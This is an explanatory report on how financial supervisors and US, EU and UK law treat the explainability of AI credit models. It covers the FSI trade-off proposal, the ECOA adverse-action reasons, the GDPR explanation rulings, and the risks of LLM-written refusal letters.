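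OSFI addresses explainability earlier and more often. The owner of an AI model considers how much explainability it needs when making the case for building it. Developers then follow the firm's explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's purpose and its effect on customers. An independent reviewer confirms that the outputs are "appropriately explainable", and before launch the firm reviews the requirements again and gives explanatory outputs to the appropriate stakeholders. OSFI defines model stakeholders as people involved in the model's life cycle, use and governance, such as developers, users and the legal team, so the term doesn't seem to include refused applicants.

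FINMA pays more attention to the audience for an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA examined explainability in greater depth where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It wanted to understand what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust.

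Under SS1/23, the PRA also expects documentation that would let an independent expert understand how a model operates and replicate its results. The American guidance dropped its reference to an outside reader in April. The PRA accepts less detailed documentation for vendor models, since vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information, but it must still be detailed enough for the bank to validate its own use of the product.

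*Regulating AI in the financial sector*, an earlier FSI paper (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), suggested that model risk guidance should help firms choose explanation techniques and judge how well they work. Neither SS1/23 nor E-23 does this. The PRA's slides suggest that firms need the help because SHAP, LIME and similar methods assume that a model's inputs are unrelated to one another, which is rarely true of real data. For instance, people who use most of their card limits also tend to miss payments.

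The PRA's researchers tested four explanation methods on four types of model, using data for which they knew the true importance of each input. The most important input came first in only 5 of the 16 combinations. In three of them, an input whose true rank was 35th or 36th came second. The PRA concluded that such techniques are "likely to mislead regarding importance of different features". This unusually blunt warning from a supervisor applies to the same kind of evidence that the US agencies allow in place of a theoretical review.

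Banks do not seem eager for more detailed rules. In 2026, Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, told the Chancellor that most participants in a separate series of AI roundtables did not yet see the need for them.

### When nobody can explain the model

In Canada, a firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it adopts compensating measures or if the people responsible justify using it anyway. The second condition could apply broadly. OSFI suggests reducing the remaining risk through limits on use, closer monitoring, extra capital and more conservative assumptions, but it does not list any weakness that rules a model out. In Britain, a bank that finds significant deficiencies should consider allowing the model only under strict controls, or prohibiting its use for certain purposes.

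The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter, at least about third-party models. Under its 2022 standards, a bank must not consider such a model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues contrast this with Japan's Financial Services Agency, which concedes that validators may have to work from the best information available.

If the Emirati rule covers LLMs, a literal reading would exclude almost all commercial ones, because their developers do not fully disclose how they trained them. It might also exclude many other AI systems, since half the firms in a 2024 UK survey only partly understood the AI they used. But the rule does give banks leverage over vendors reluctant to share documentation. OSFI puts similar but milder pressure on firms. When they asked what to do about unwilling vendors, OSFI made no exception and told them they were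 responsible for getting adequate documentation. MAS likewise holds firms accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) set out a longer list of options in July 2025. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, supervisors should require insurers to give meaningful explanations of AI outcomes, especially where these materially affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could limit itself to simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. It could also use a complex model with SHAP or LIME, as long as it recognizes their limits. Where the risk is high or the explanation tools are too weak, it could switch to a simpler model. If it still cannot explain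 the model as well as it wants, it should consider documented safeguards such as human oversight.

The IAIS also gives an example of what an insurer might tell a customer using SHAP: driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer could not tell from this whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium. A supervisor who accepts a complex model because it comes with an attribution tool should probably look at the explanation customers receive.

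Capital models are a special case because a bank that underestimates its risks can hold less capital. In 2001, when the Basel Committee consulted on letting banks use internal ratings to calculate capital for credit risk, it warned that a "black box" that staff did not understand well gave no confidence in the results. Dutch supervisors have pointed out that the Basel rules on credit risk models require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but AI sometimes produces a counterintuitive estimate that turns out to be more accurate. Even so, some banks have used machine learning to calculate their capital for credit risk, including Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that the ECB supervises.

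### The FSI's proposed trade-off

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors may have to accept some models that firms cannot fully explain. They argue that under risk-based guidance, supervisors demand more of riskier models, and a model that is hard to explain usually gets a higher risk rating. As a side effect, a bank that uses a neural network for loan decisions faces harder questions about the model's reasoning than a bank that uses a scorecard, and is less able to answer them.

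If supervisors applied the requirements strictly, banks might not be able to use such networks, because nobody can conclusively attribute their outputs to particular combinations of inputs. Explanation techniques only partly solve this problem. The explanations they produce can misdescribe the model and can change greatly after a small change in the data, and there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

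But refusing these models also has drawbacks. If a network predicts defaults better than a scorecard, a bank that uses it makes fewer bad loans and can approve some good borrowers whom the scorecard would have refused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a prohibition could therefore work against financial stability and customers' interests, which supervisors want to protect.

The first suggestion, a modest one that comes from the European Banking Authority, is that developers justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. The second is to let a firm use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The shortfall would have to be limited, supervisors would consider how risky the use was, and the firm would need safeguards.

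For the car loan, stability testing could mean submitting the same application many times, and then again with trivial changes, to see whether the decision stays the same. Outside testers might repeat these tests. The bank would monitor the model's results and have people oversee it. A circuit breaker would stop the model automatically in an extreme situation, such as an overnight jump in its refusal rate from 20% to 60%. The bank would also need to be ready to work without the model at short notice.

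For capital models, supervisors could allow AI only for certain types of exposure or apply a stricter floor. In a simplified example, if the standard method requires $100 million of capital, the bank's network calculates $60 million, and the floor is 80%, the bank would have to hold $80 million. The floor limits how much an unexplained error could reduce the bank's capital, but it doesn't make the error easier to find.

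Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about LLMs. Newer models can write out reasoning that resembles a person's, but the authors warn that an appealing explanation does not guarantee that it represents the model's internal process. A bank can read the prompt it gives an LLM without knowing how the LLM uses it. Since firms may never learn how the underlying models were trained, the paper suggests that this lack of explainability may confine LLMs to low-risk activities. (It also notes that a firm can narrow an LLM's output by supplying relevant documents, which makes the output easier to check but does not reveal how the LLM arrived at it.)

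### Better performance, but for whom?

One objection is that choosing an interpretable model may sacrifice little accuracy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, doubt that complex models always predict better than interpretable ones. The PRA similarly told banks in its slides that a simpler technique may be more appropriate or reliable where the gains from AI are limited.

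This means that fewer models would qualify under the FSI proposal, perhaps far fewer than banks would like, but it does not defeat the proposal, which already requires a clear gain. Proving the gain could also be difficult. The PRA warned that developers often test models on clean data and then deploy them in messier conditions, so the test results look too good. Standard tests, which hold back part of a dataset, can miss the problem if the whole dataset is unrepresentative. Lending datasets often are, because they leave out everyone the bank refused.

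The objection on behalf of the refused applicant is harder to answer. If an LLM that decides on car loans refuses the woman's application 100 times out of 100 and cites her income every time, it passes the stability test. Her heavy card use could still have caused every refusal, and she would not learn this from a circuit breaker or a capital floor.

The bank could instead lower only the card-use figure and ask the LLM again. If the LLM then approved her, the bank would have learned something specific about why she was refused. But this test is a way of explaining the decision, not a safeguard that makes up for being unable to explain it, so a bank that can do it reliably has less need of a waiver.

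Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly anticipate the problem, observing that firms usually apply higher explainability standards to decisions they must explain to customers or regulators, and that poor explainability makes it harder to meet duties toward customers. Their proposal therefore seems best suited to uses where nobody outside the firm needs an individual reason, such as estimating next year's losses on a whole loan book. For a refused car loan, the IAIS's suggestion is more attractive. The bank could let the scorecard decide and use the complex model in the background to find cases where the scorecard may be wrong. It would lose some accuracy, but the applicant would get a reason that someone could check.

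## Reasons US lenders must give when they refuse credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a US lender that refuses a car loan to be able to give the applicant its specific, principal reasons, however well its model predicts defaults. US law has no waiver of the kind Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

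In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB gave two purposes for requiring reasons, citing a Senate report on the 1976 Act and a 1983 appeals court decision, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* The first is to deter discrimination. A lender that has to put its reasons in writing will find it harder to refuse someone because of her race, and it leaves evidence if those reasons are false. The second is to tell applicants why the lender refused them, so that they can work on their credit or point out a mistake.

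A reason can serve the first purpose well but the second badly. For example, "age of automobile" may be the true reason for a refusal, but the applicant may not see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

### What section 1002.9 requires

Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it can include its reasons or tell her she has a right to request them, and the CFPB provides sample forms for both. The duty also covers existing accounts, so a bank that cuts one customer's card limit must generally give her reasons too.

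The duty to give reasons can begin when a customer only asks about credit. In an example from the CFPB, a customer asks whether she could get a mortgage, and the bank looks at her information and tells her it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy. The CFPB treats this as denying an application, so the bank must follow the notice rules. The example does not mention chatbots, but it does not require a human to give the answer either, so a bank whose customer-service LLM answers such questions could be refusing credit without knowing it.

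Under Regulation B, it is not enough for a lender to tell an applicant that the refusal was based on its internal standards or policies, or that she failed to reach the qualifying score. "You scored 180 and we require 200" is therefore an inadequate statement of reasons, even though it is true of the woman's application.

The lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored" and include every principal one, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

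The "actually considered" test also limits which reasons a lender can give when a decision has more than one stage. Many lenders score an application first and have a loan officer review it if it passes. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If she passes and the officer refuses her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. They come from both stages only if her score fell into a gray band, where it neither approved nor refused her, and the officer then refused her. An LLM with access to her whole file could easily give a reason from the wrong stage. If she was refused at scoring, it might cite a recent change of job because an officer would have cared about it, even though no officer saw the application.

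### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary gives two example methods, one comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed and the other with all applicants. The two methods rank the woman's card use and payment record in opposite orders. The lender can calculate the averages for either comparison while developing the scorecard or while using it.

The CFPB accepts other methods of choosing the reasons if their results are "substantially similar," but it does not define that phrase. That leaves room for attribution methods. Shanklin and colleagues note that researchers have proposed these methods for more complex models.

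Software should make this comparison before an LLM starts writing. The woman earned 55 points for her payment record, 30 for card use, 60 for income and 35 for length of residence. An LLM given only those four numbers might reasonably pick the two lowest, card use and length of residence, as the reasons for refusal. But people who narrowly pass average 34 points for length of residence, one fewer than she earned. They average 15 points more than she did for payment record, her second-highest score.

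### The separate duty to disclose score factors

If the bank also bought a credit score from a credit bureau and used it in the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second set of disclosures. The bank must tell the applicant that it relied on information from an outside source, and it must give her the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. It normally lists at most four factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries about her credit is one of them. FCRA's notice rules also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who act on consumer reports.

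The key factors disclosed under FCRA explain the credit bureau's score. ECOA requires the bank to give the principal reasons for its own decision, and the CFPB is explicit that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy this duty. Telling the applicant that the bank obtained a credit report does not satisfy it either. If the bank refused her because the report listed overdue debts, it must give the overdue debts as the reason.

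A proper letter may therefore contain two different lists, which is awkward to read. If a bank asks an LLM for one smooth explanation, the LLM could well merge them. If recent inquiries lowered her bureau score but the bank's own scorecard doesn't include them, a merged letter would give her a reason for the refusal that the bank never scored.

The writer also needs to know where each piece of data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. If she supplied her own rent receipts, the FCRA duty about outside sources would not arise. The same article reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, so a factor can be stated accurately and still be unlawful.

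### The circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) states that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately. In practice, a lender should not use a model to refuse people unless it can find out why the model refused them.

The second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. If no box describes the real reason, the lender must change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in, rather than tick the nearest box. The CFPB gave the example of a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that her profession mattered because it affected her future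 income.

Another example concerned a bank that cuts a customer's credit line because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the bank would likely have to give details such as the type of establishment or the type of goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged in a complaint that the card company CompuCredit had done something similar, limiting customers' credit for shopping at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

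Within a month, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) set out the industry objection in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*. They objected to the CFPB's remark that specificity was "particularly important" for complex algorithms. They thought this set a higher standard for one kind of technology, although the 2022 circular had promised the same standard for all. They also thought the shopping example would force lenders to explain how or why a factor counted, which the official commentary does not require. They did not dispute the rule about the nearest box, which had been in Regulation B for decades.

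The objection is weaker for the shopping example than it first appears. If the model took points off for purchases at pawn shops, "purchases at pawn shops" names the factor without explaining how or why it counted. Regulation B already calls for that much precision. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", even though the sample form offers the broader "insufficient credit references".

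The case for giving a broad reason such as "purchasing history" is stronger when a vendor reduces thousands of purchases to one index of spending habits and the model scores only that index. The phrase then fairly describes the factor scored, and the commentary does not clearly require the lender to name the shops and goods behind it, though the applicant would still want those details.

Mogilnicki and Stein also complained that the CFPB had consulted nobody, and they correctly warned that the next administration could easily rescind guidance made this way.

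### What the CFPB withdrew and what it left in place

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave three general reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not consider people's reliance on the old guidance a reason to keep it. It did not identify an error in either circular. It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

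The circulars were policy statements for enforcement agencies and never imposed legal requirements of their own. Most of their content also appears elsewhere.

| Position in the circulars | Where it stands now |
|---|---|
| A complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving reasons | The duty in the Act and Regulation B has no exception for complex technology |
| Ticking the nearest box is not enough | Still in Regulation B, Appendix C |
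| "Bank references" and "credit references" are different reasons | Still in Regulation B, Appendix C |
| The lender must disclose a factor even if it surprises the applicant | Still in the official commentary ("age of automobile") |
| "Insufficient projected income" probably misdescribes a refusal based on profession | No matching example, though it follows fairly directly from the accuracy requirement |
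| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | No matching example, and open to argument |

The practical effect of withdrawing the guidance is weaker enforcement. The CFPB said it would give low priority to pursuing lenders that did not follow it. It pointed out that state attorneys general and the federal banking agencies have overlapping powers, and applicants can still sue under the Act.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, publishing the final rule on April 22, 2026, with an effective date of July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The largest change removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group much more than others, even without any intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in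 a less harmful way. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to favor or disfavor people on that basis.

The rule did not change the notice duty. The CFPB amended sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and parts of the commentary, but not section 1002.9, its commentary or the sample forms. The new commentary on special credit programs repeats that a lender must notify rejected applicants as section 1002.9 requires. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which criticizes the rule, also lists adverse action notices among the parts left unchanged.

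Still, removing the effects test weakens one of the two purposes of the notice. Suppose recent immigrants keep losing points for length of residence. Letters citing that factor could once have helped them bring a federal claim about its effect. Under the new text, they would have to show that the bank chose the factor to disadvantage them. Some state laws still allow claims based on effects, and so does the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, but someone applying for a car loan in a state without such a law now has less protection. A false reason may matter more than before, because a lender that hides its real reason gives the applicant some evidence of intent.

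The courts could still strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance is asking a federal court in Washington to vacate it, and two more groups sued in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The disputed provisions do not include section 1002.9, so the notice duty should remain in force whichever side wins.

States can also require more. Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will make banks disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

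### A generated letter, clause by clause

Suppose the bank compares the woman with people who narrowly passed. Its software finds two principal reasons, card use and payment record, and sends them to an LLM along with her file, which shows that she is using 85% of her card limits. The table gives invented examples of sentences the LLM might write, with verdicts based on the texts above. No court or agency has ruled on this letter.

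| Sentence in the letter | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We are unable to approve your application for a car loan." | Required, in any words | The lender must describe the action it took but need not call it "adverse action" |
| "The main reasons were the share of your card limits in use and your payment record." | Required, and sufficient as a statement of reasons | It names both principal reasons and no others |
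| "Your score was 180, and we require 200." | Permitted, not required | It is true, but could not replace the reasons |
| "You were using 85% of your card limits, which lowered your score." | Permitted, not required | It explains how the factor counted, and the bank can check it against the file |
| "Your income was also low for a loan of this size." | Breach: wrong factor | Income was her best factor, above average on both comparisons |
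| "Your recent change of job suggested some instability." | Breach: invented cause | The scorecard has no such factor |
| "Your card use shows that your household is short of money." | Probably a breach: invented cause | The bank scored card use and knows nothing about her household's finances |
| "If you bring your card use below 30%, we will approve you." | Not required, and risky | It is true of today's scorecard if nothing else changes, but it reads as a promise |
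| "We treat every applicant fairly." (in place of the standard ECOA statement) | Breach | The notice must contain wording substantially similar to the statement in Regulation B |

The sentence about her household can mislead the applicant, even though it seems only to explain why card use matters. Lenders are allowed to give such explanations, but a scorecard built from past repayment records shows only that people who use most of their limits default more often. Possibly nobody at the bank knows why. An LLM can supply a plausible cause, and the applicant will naturally assume the bank found this out about her.

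An omission is harder to spot, because every sentence that remains is true. Suppose the LLM shortens the second sentence to "The main reason was the share of your card limits in use." Leaving out her payment record would very likely breach the rule. Under the commentary, the reasons depend on how far she fell below the average on each factor, and her payment record accounts for 15 of the 37 points she lost on the two. On the other approved comparison, it comes first. The bank could argue that card use was decisive, because she would have passed with a typical figure for card use but not with a typical payment record, but that is not the test in the commentary.

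The bank's own instructions can cause the opposite mistake. If someone tells the LLM to give four reasons because the sample letters seem to have about that many, it will have to add income and length of residence, even though neither counted against the applicant in the comparison the bank chose.

A letter can also break a different part of Regulation B. Suppose the file shows that the applicant is retired, and the LLM adds, "At this stage of life you may find it hard to get a five-year loan." The 2026 rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, but the ban still covers written statements that the lender should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal on grounds such as age. The CFPB's examples of prohibited statements include telling a retired applicant not to bother applying. A bank that mails generated letters without reading them would have trouble arguing that it could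 not have known what was in them.

The bank also may not be able to blame a vendor for errors in the notice. When an applicant applies through a third party such as a car dealer, and the dealer sends the notice, the bank is not liable for the dealer's errors if it supplied accurate information on time and maintained reasonable procedures. That provision covers applications made through third parties, so it probably does not protect a bank whose own letter-writing software misstates the reasons.

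### Whether plainer prose is worth the exposure

The first two sentences of the letter, with the standard ECOA statement and any FCRA disclosures, meet nearly all the legal requirements. Adding a third sentence about card use cannot improve the bank's compliance and can harm it if the sentence is wrong. If a bank sends 10,000 letters with three optional sentences in each, and 1% of those sentences are false, it will have sent about 300 false statements. Some may breach section 1002.9, and others may cause problems under the separate federal ban on deceptive practices.

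Each added sentence also moves the bank's notice further from the CFPB's sample forms, which protect a lender that uses them properly. A cautious compliance officer would therefore send only the list of reasons.

The argument for saying more is that lenders have a duty to inform. "Share of card limits in use" may mean very little to the woman. If she pays her cards off every month, she may think that using them heavily makes her look reliable. The sentence with the 85% figure shows her which way the factor counted and lets her notice that the bank included an old balance she has already paid. One reason the CFPB gave for requiring notices is that they help applicants correct mistakes, and a bare label does this poorly. The bank also bears the legal risk of a fuller letter while the applicant gets most of the benefit, so banks left to themselves will probably explain too little.

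This is a good argument for the sentence about 85%, which anyone with the file can check, but not for the sentence about her household, which would leave her worse informed. It also supports plain writing more than it supports using LLMs. With only four factors, the bank could have someone write one clear sentence for each, have a lawyer approve them once, and use ordinary software to fill in the number.

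An LLM is more useful when a credit model draws on thousands of inputs, or when the applicant writes back to ask which card the bank meant. No one can write every possible explanation and reply in advance, so the bank would have to check each one the LLM writes against its records before sending it.

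## Explanation rights of borrowers in the EU and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people whose loan applications a lender's automated system rejects the right to ask how the system reached that result. US lenders have to give applicants only the principal reasons for a refusal.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A lender may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the borrower, if EU or national law authorizes them, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her express her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

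Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what personal data an organization holds about them. If the organization has made an automated decision of the kind covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", normally within a month of the request. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

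### When a credit score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which raises the question of who must explain a refusal. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case usually called SCHUFA after the German agency involved, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

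The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the agency could refuse to give one by saying it had made no decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If lenders often approved people with low scores, the score would probably not count as a decision. A borrower can't easily find out how often lenders do this.

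The bank in the running example uses its own scorecard and refuses everyone below 200 points, so it clearly makes an automated decision. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply when an LLM recommends refusals and a loan officer signs almost all of them. The Court has not ruled on that arrangement.

### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She asked for an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company provided nothing more.

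A court in Vienna then had to decide what information the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check the company's account. She had reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

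The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and let her understand which of her data the company had used. A complex formula alone would not meet that standard, nor would a detailed description of every step. The company could not refuse to explain its system because it was complex.

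The judges suggested that the company could explain such a score by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. They left it to the Vienna court to decide whether that would be intelligible enough. They also held that the company had to explain any difference between the "equal weighting" result and the actual result.

The judges were less clear about how the customer could check the explanation. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false information if nobody could verify it. The judges confirmed her right to check her personal data, but they did not adopt the expert's list or expressly require enough detail for her to test the explanation herself.

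The EU Court of Justice ruled that Austria's general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must instead give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. A regulator or judge may therefore be able to compare an explanation with the real system even when the borrower cannot.

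### Two newer rights and their dates

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, gives borrowers a wider right. Member states had to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including ordinary car loans, but not mortgages. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

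The word "involves" means that the directive's right doesn't depend on whether a human or a computer really made the decision. If a loan officer considers a computed score along with other evidence, the directive's right applies, though the GDPR's may not.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person who believes such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. It may therefore add little for car loans, but matter more when a loan officer uses an AI score in refusing a mortgage.

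It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general start date is August 2, 2026, and Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave consumers that date for this right. But in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the classification rules and main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for credit assessment is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

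The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the rules it did postpone. On paper, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August, although the rules that make a credit system high-risk do not apply yet. But the European Union also reworded the exemption for older systems. Read literally, the new wording means that the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A bank could argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation of its current credit model until it significantly redesigns the model.

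| Law | When the right applies | What the borrower can ask for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including some credit scores | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An assessment for consumer credit that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment and a review | November 20, 2026 |
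| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk AI system, if no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026 on paper, but probably December 2027 or later in practice |
| UK GDPR, as amended | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Meaningful information about the logic, and a chance to contest the decision | Amended rules since February 2026 |

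BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. That seems right about intelligibility, since an explanation the borrower cannot follow is hardly "clear and meaningful". BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers spot breaches such as poor data validation or missing human oversight. The wording of Article 86 supports this less clearly, and lenders are unlikely to volunteer such information without official guidelines, which BEUC wants the EU to write.

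### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and Parliament loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in February 2026. A British lender no longer has to fit an automated refusal into one of Article 22's three exceptions, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

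The lender must still give the applicant information about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. These safeguards apply when nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision, including when a clerk approves every automated refusal without looking at it. They do not apply if an officer really considers the case, and neither the EU's new directive nor its AI Act replaces them for an ordinary British loan.

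The right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions also remains in the UK version of Article 15. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but do not have to follow them, because the Court of Justice issued both after 2020. A British lender could therefore argue that it owes a less detailed explanation than the one Dun & Bradstreet requires, which covers "the procedure and principles actually applied". The 2025 Act does not clearly settle the point.

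### Which factors, or how

A European applicant given only the two labels that satisfy Regulation B (card use and payment record) would not learn that the bank had added up points, that it had also scored her income and length of residence, or what would have changed the result.

A European bank might instead write: "We add up points for your payment record, the share of your card limits you use, your income and how long you have lived at your address. You scored 180, and we approve applications from 200. If you had been using less than 30% of your card limits, you would have scored 205 and we would have approved the loan." No court has approved this wording, but it describes the procedure, identifies the data and gives a change that would have led to approval. The score is useful here, although it cannot replace reasons in an American notice.

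Unlike the American reasons, this explanation needs no reference group, because the scorecard only adds four numbers and checks the total.

The American rule is in some ways more generous. A rejected applicant gets the reasons, or a notice that she can request them, without having to know about a right of access, whether a computer or a loan officer refused her. The rule also requires the lender to identify the factors that mattered most. A European lender that lists fifty inputs and gives one example of a change may leave the borrower unsure why she was refused.

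Suppose the scorecard gives 80 points to people who earn twice the applicant's salary. The bank could then truthfully write that she would have passed if her income had been twice as high. She would probably conclude that her income was the problem, although it was her best factor. The statement would therefore mislead her if the bank used it to meet the US requirement to give the principal reasons for a refusal.

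### What a generated narrative adds

LLMs are well suited to meeting the European standard's intelligibility requirement because they can turn computed results into a few plain sentences and translate them. This is more useful in Europe than in the US, where a short list of labels is often enough.

But Dun & Bradstreet's answer was also easy to read. "Equal weighting" is a simple idea, and the customer's difficulty was that it did not seem to match the assessment that had lost her the contract. An LLM can produce large numbers of answers that are easy to read but have the same problem.

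Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, saw this happen with credit refusals. They trained a model on German loan applications from the 1970s, calculated SHAP values for 100 refused applicants, and had five LLMs write explanations from the three most influential factors. In this model, lacking a checking account and having a "critical" credit history both counted in an applicant's favor. GPT-4o mini never described these values correctly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 80–94% of cases. Across all the credit narratives, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a factor's effect right 98% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 60%.

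Better LLMs clearly make fewer of these errors, and newer ones may make fewer still, but a gap remains between a SHAP value and the procedure. One of the study's narratives, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, described an applicant's requested 48-month term as "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. Van den Bulck and colleagues had put that average in the LLM's instructions. The credit model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and it never compared the applicant with an average. The comparison helps a reader see why the term might matter, but a bank that presented it as the system's method would misdescribe how the system works.

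A narrative based on changing the model's inputs is easier to defend. The bank can rerun the model with, for example, a shorter loan term and have the LLM report only the result. The bank would still have to tell the applicant which data the model used and choose changes that do not give a false impression.

If the LLM itself decides on the loan, the bank cannot tell how the LLM used the information in the borrower's file, but under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the model's complexity does not excuse the bank from explaining the decision. Before presenting the LLM's own explanation as the procedure actually applied, the bank would need evidence that the explanation matched how the LLM had reached the decision.

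## What anti-money-laundering supervisors expect to be explained

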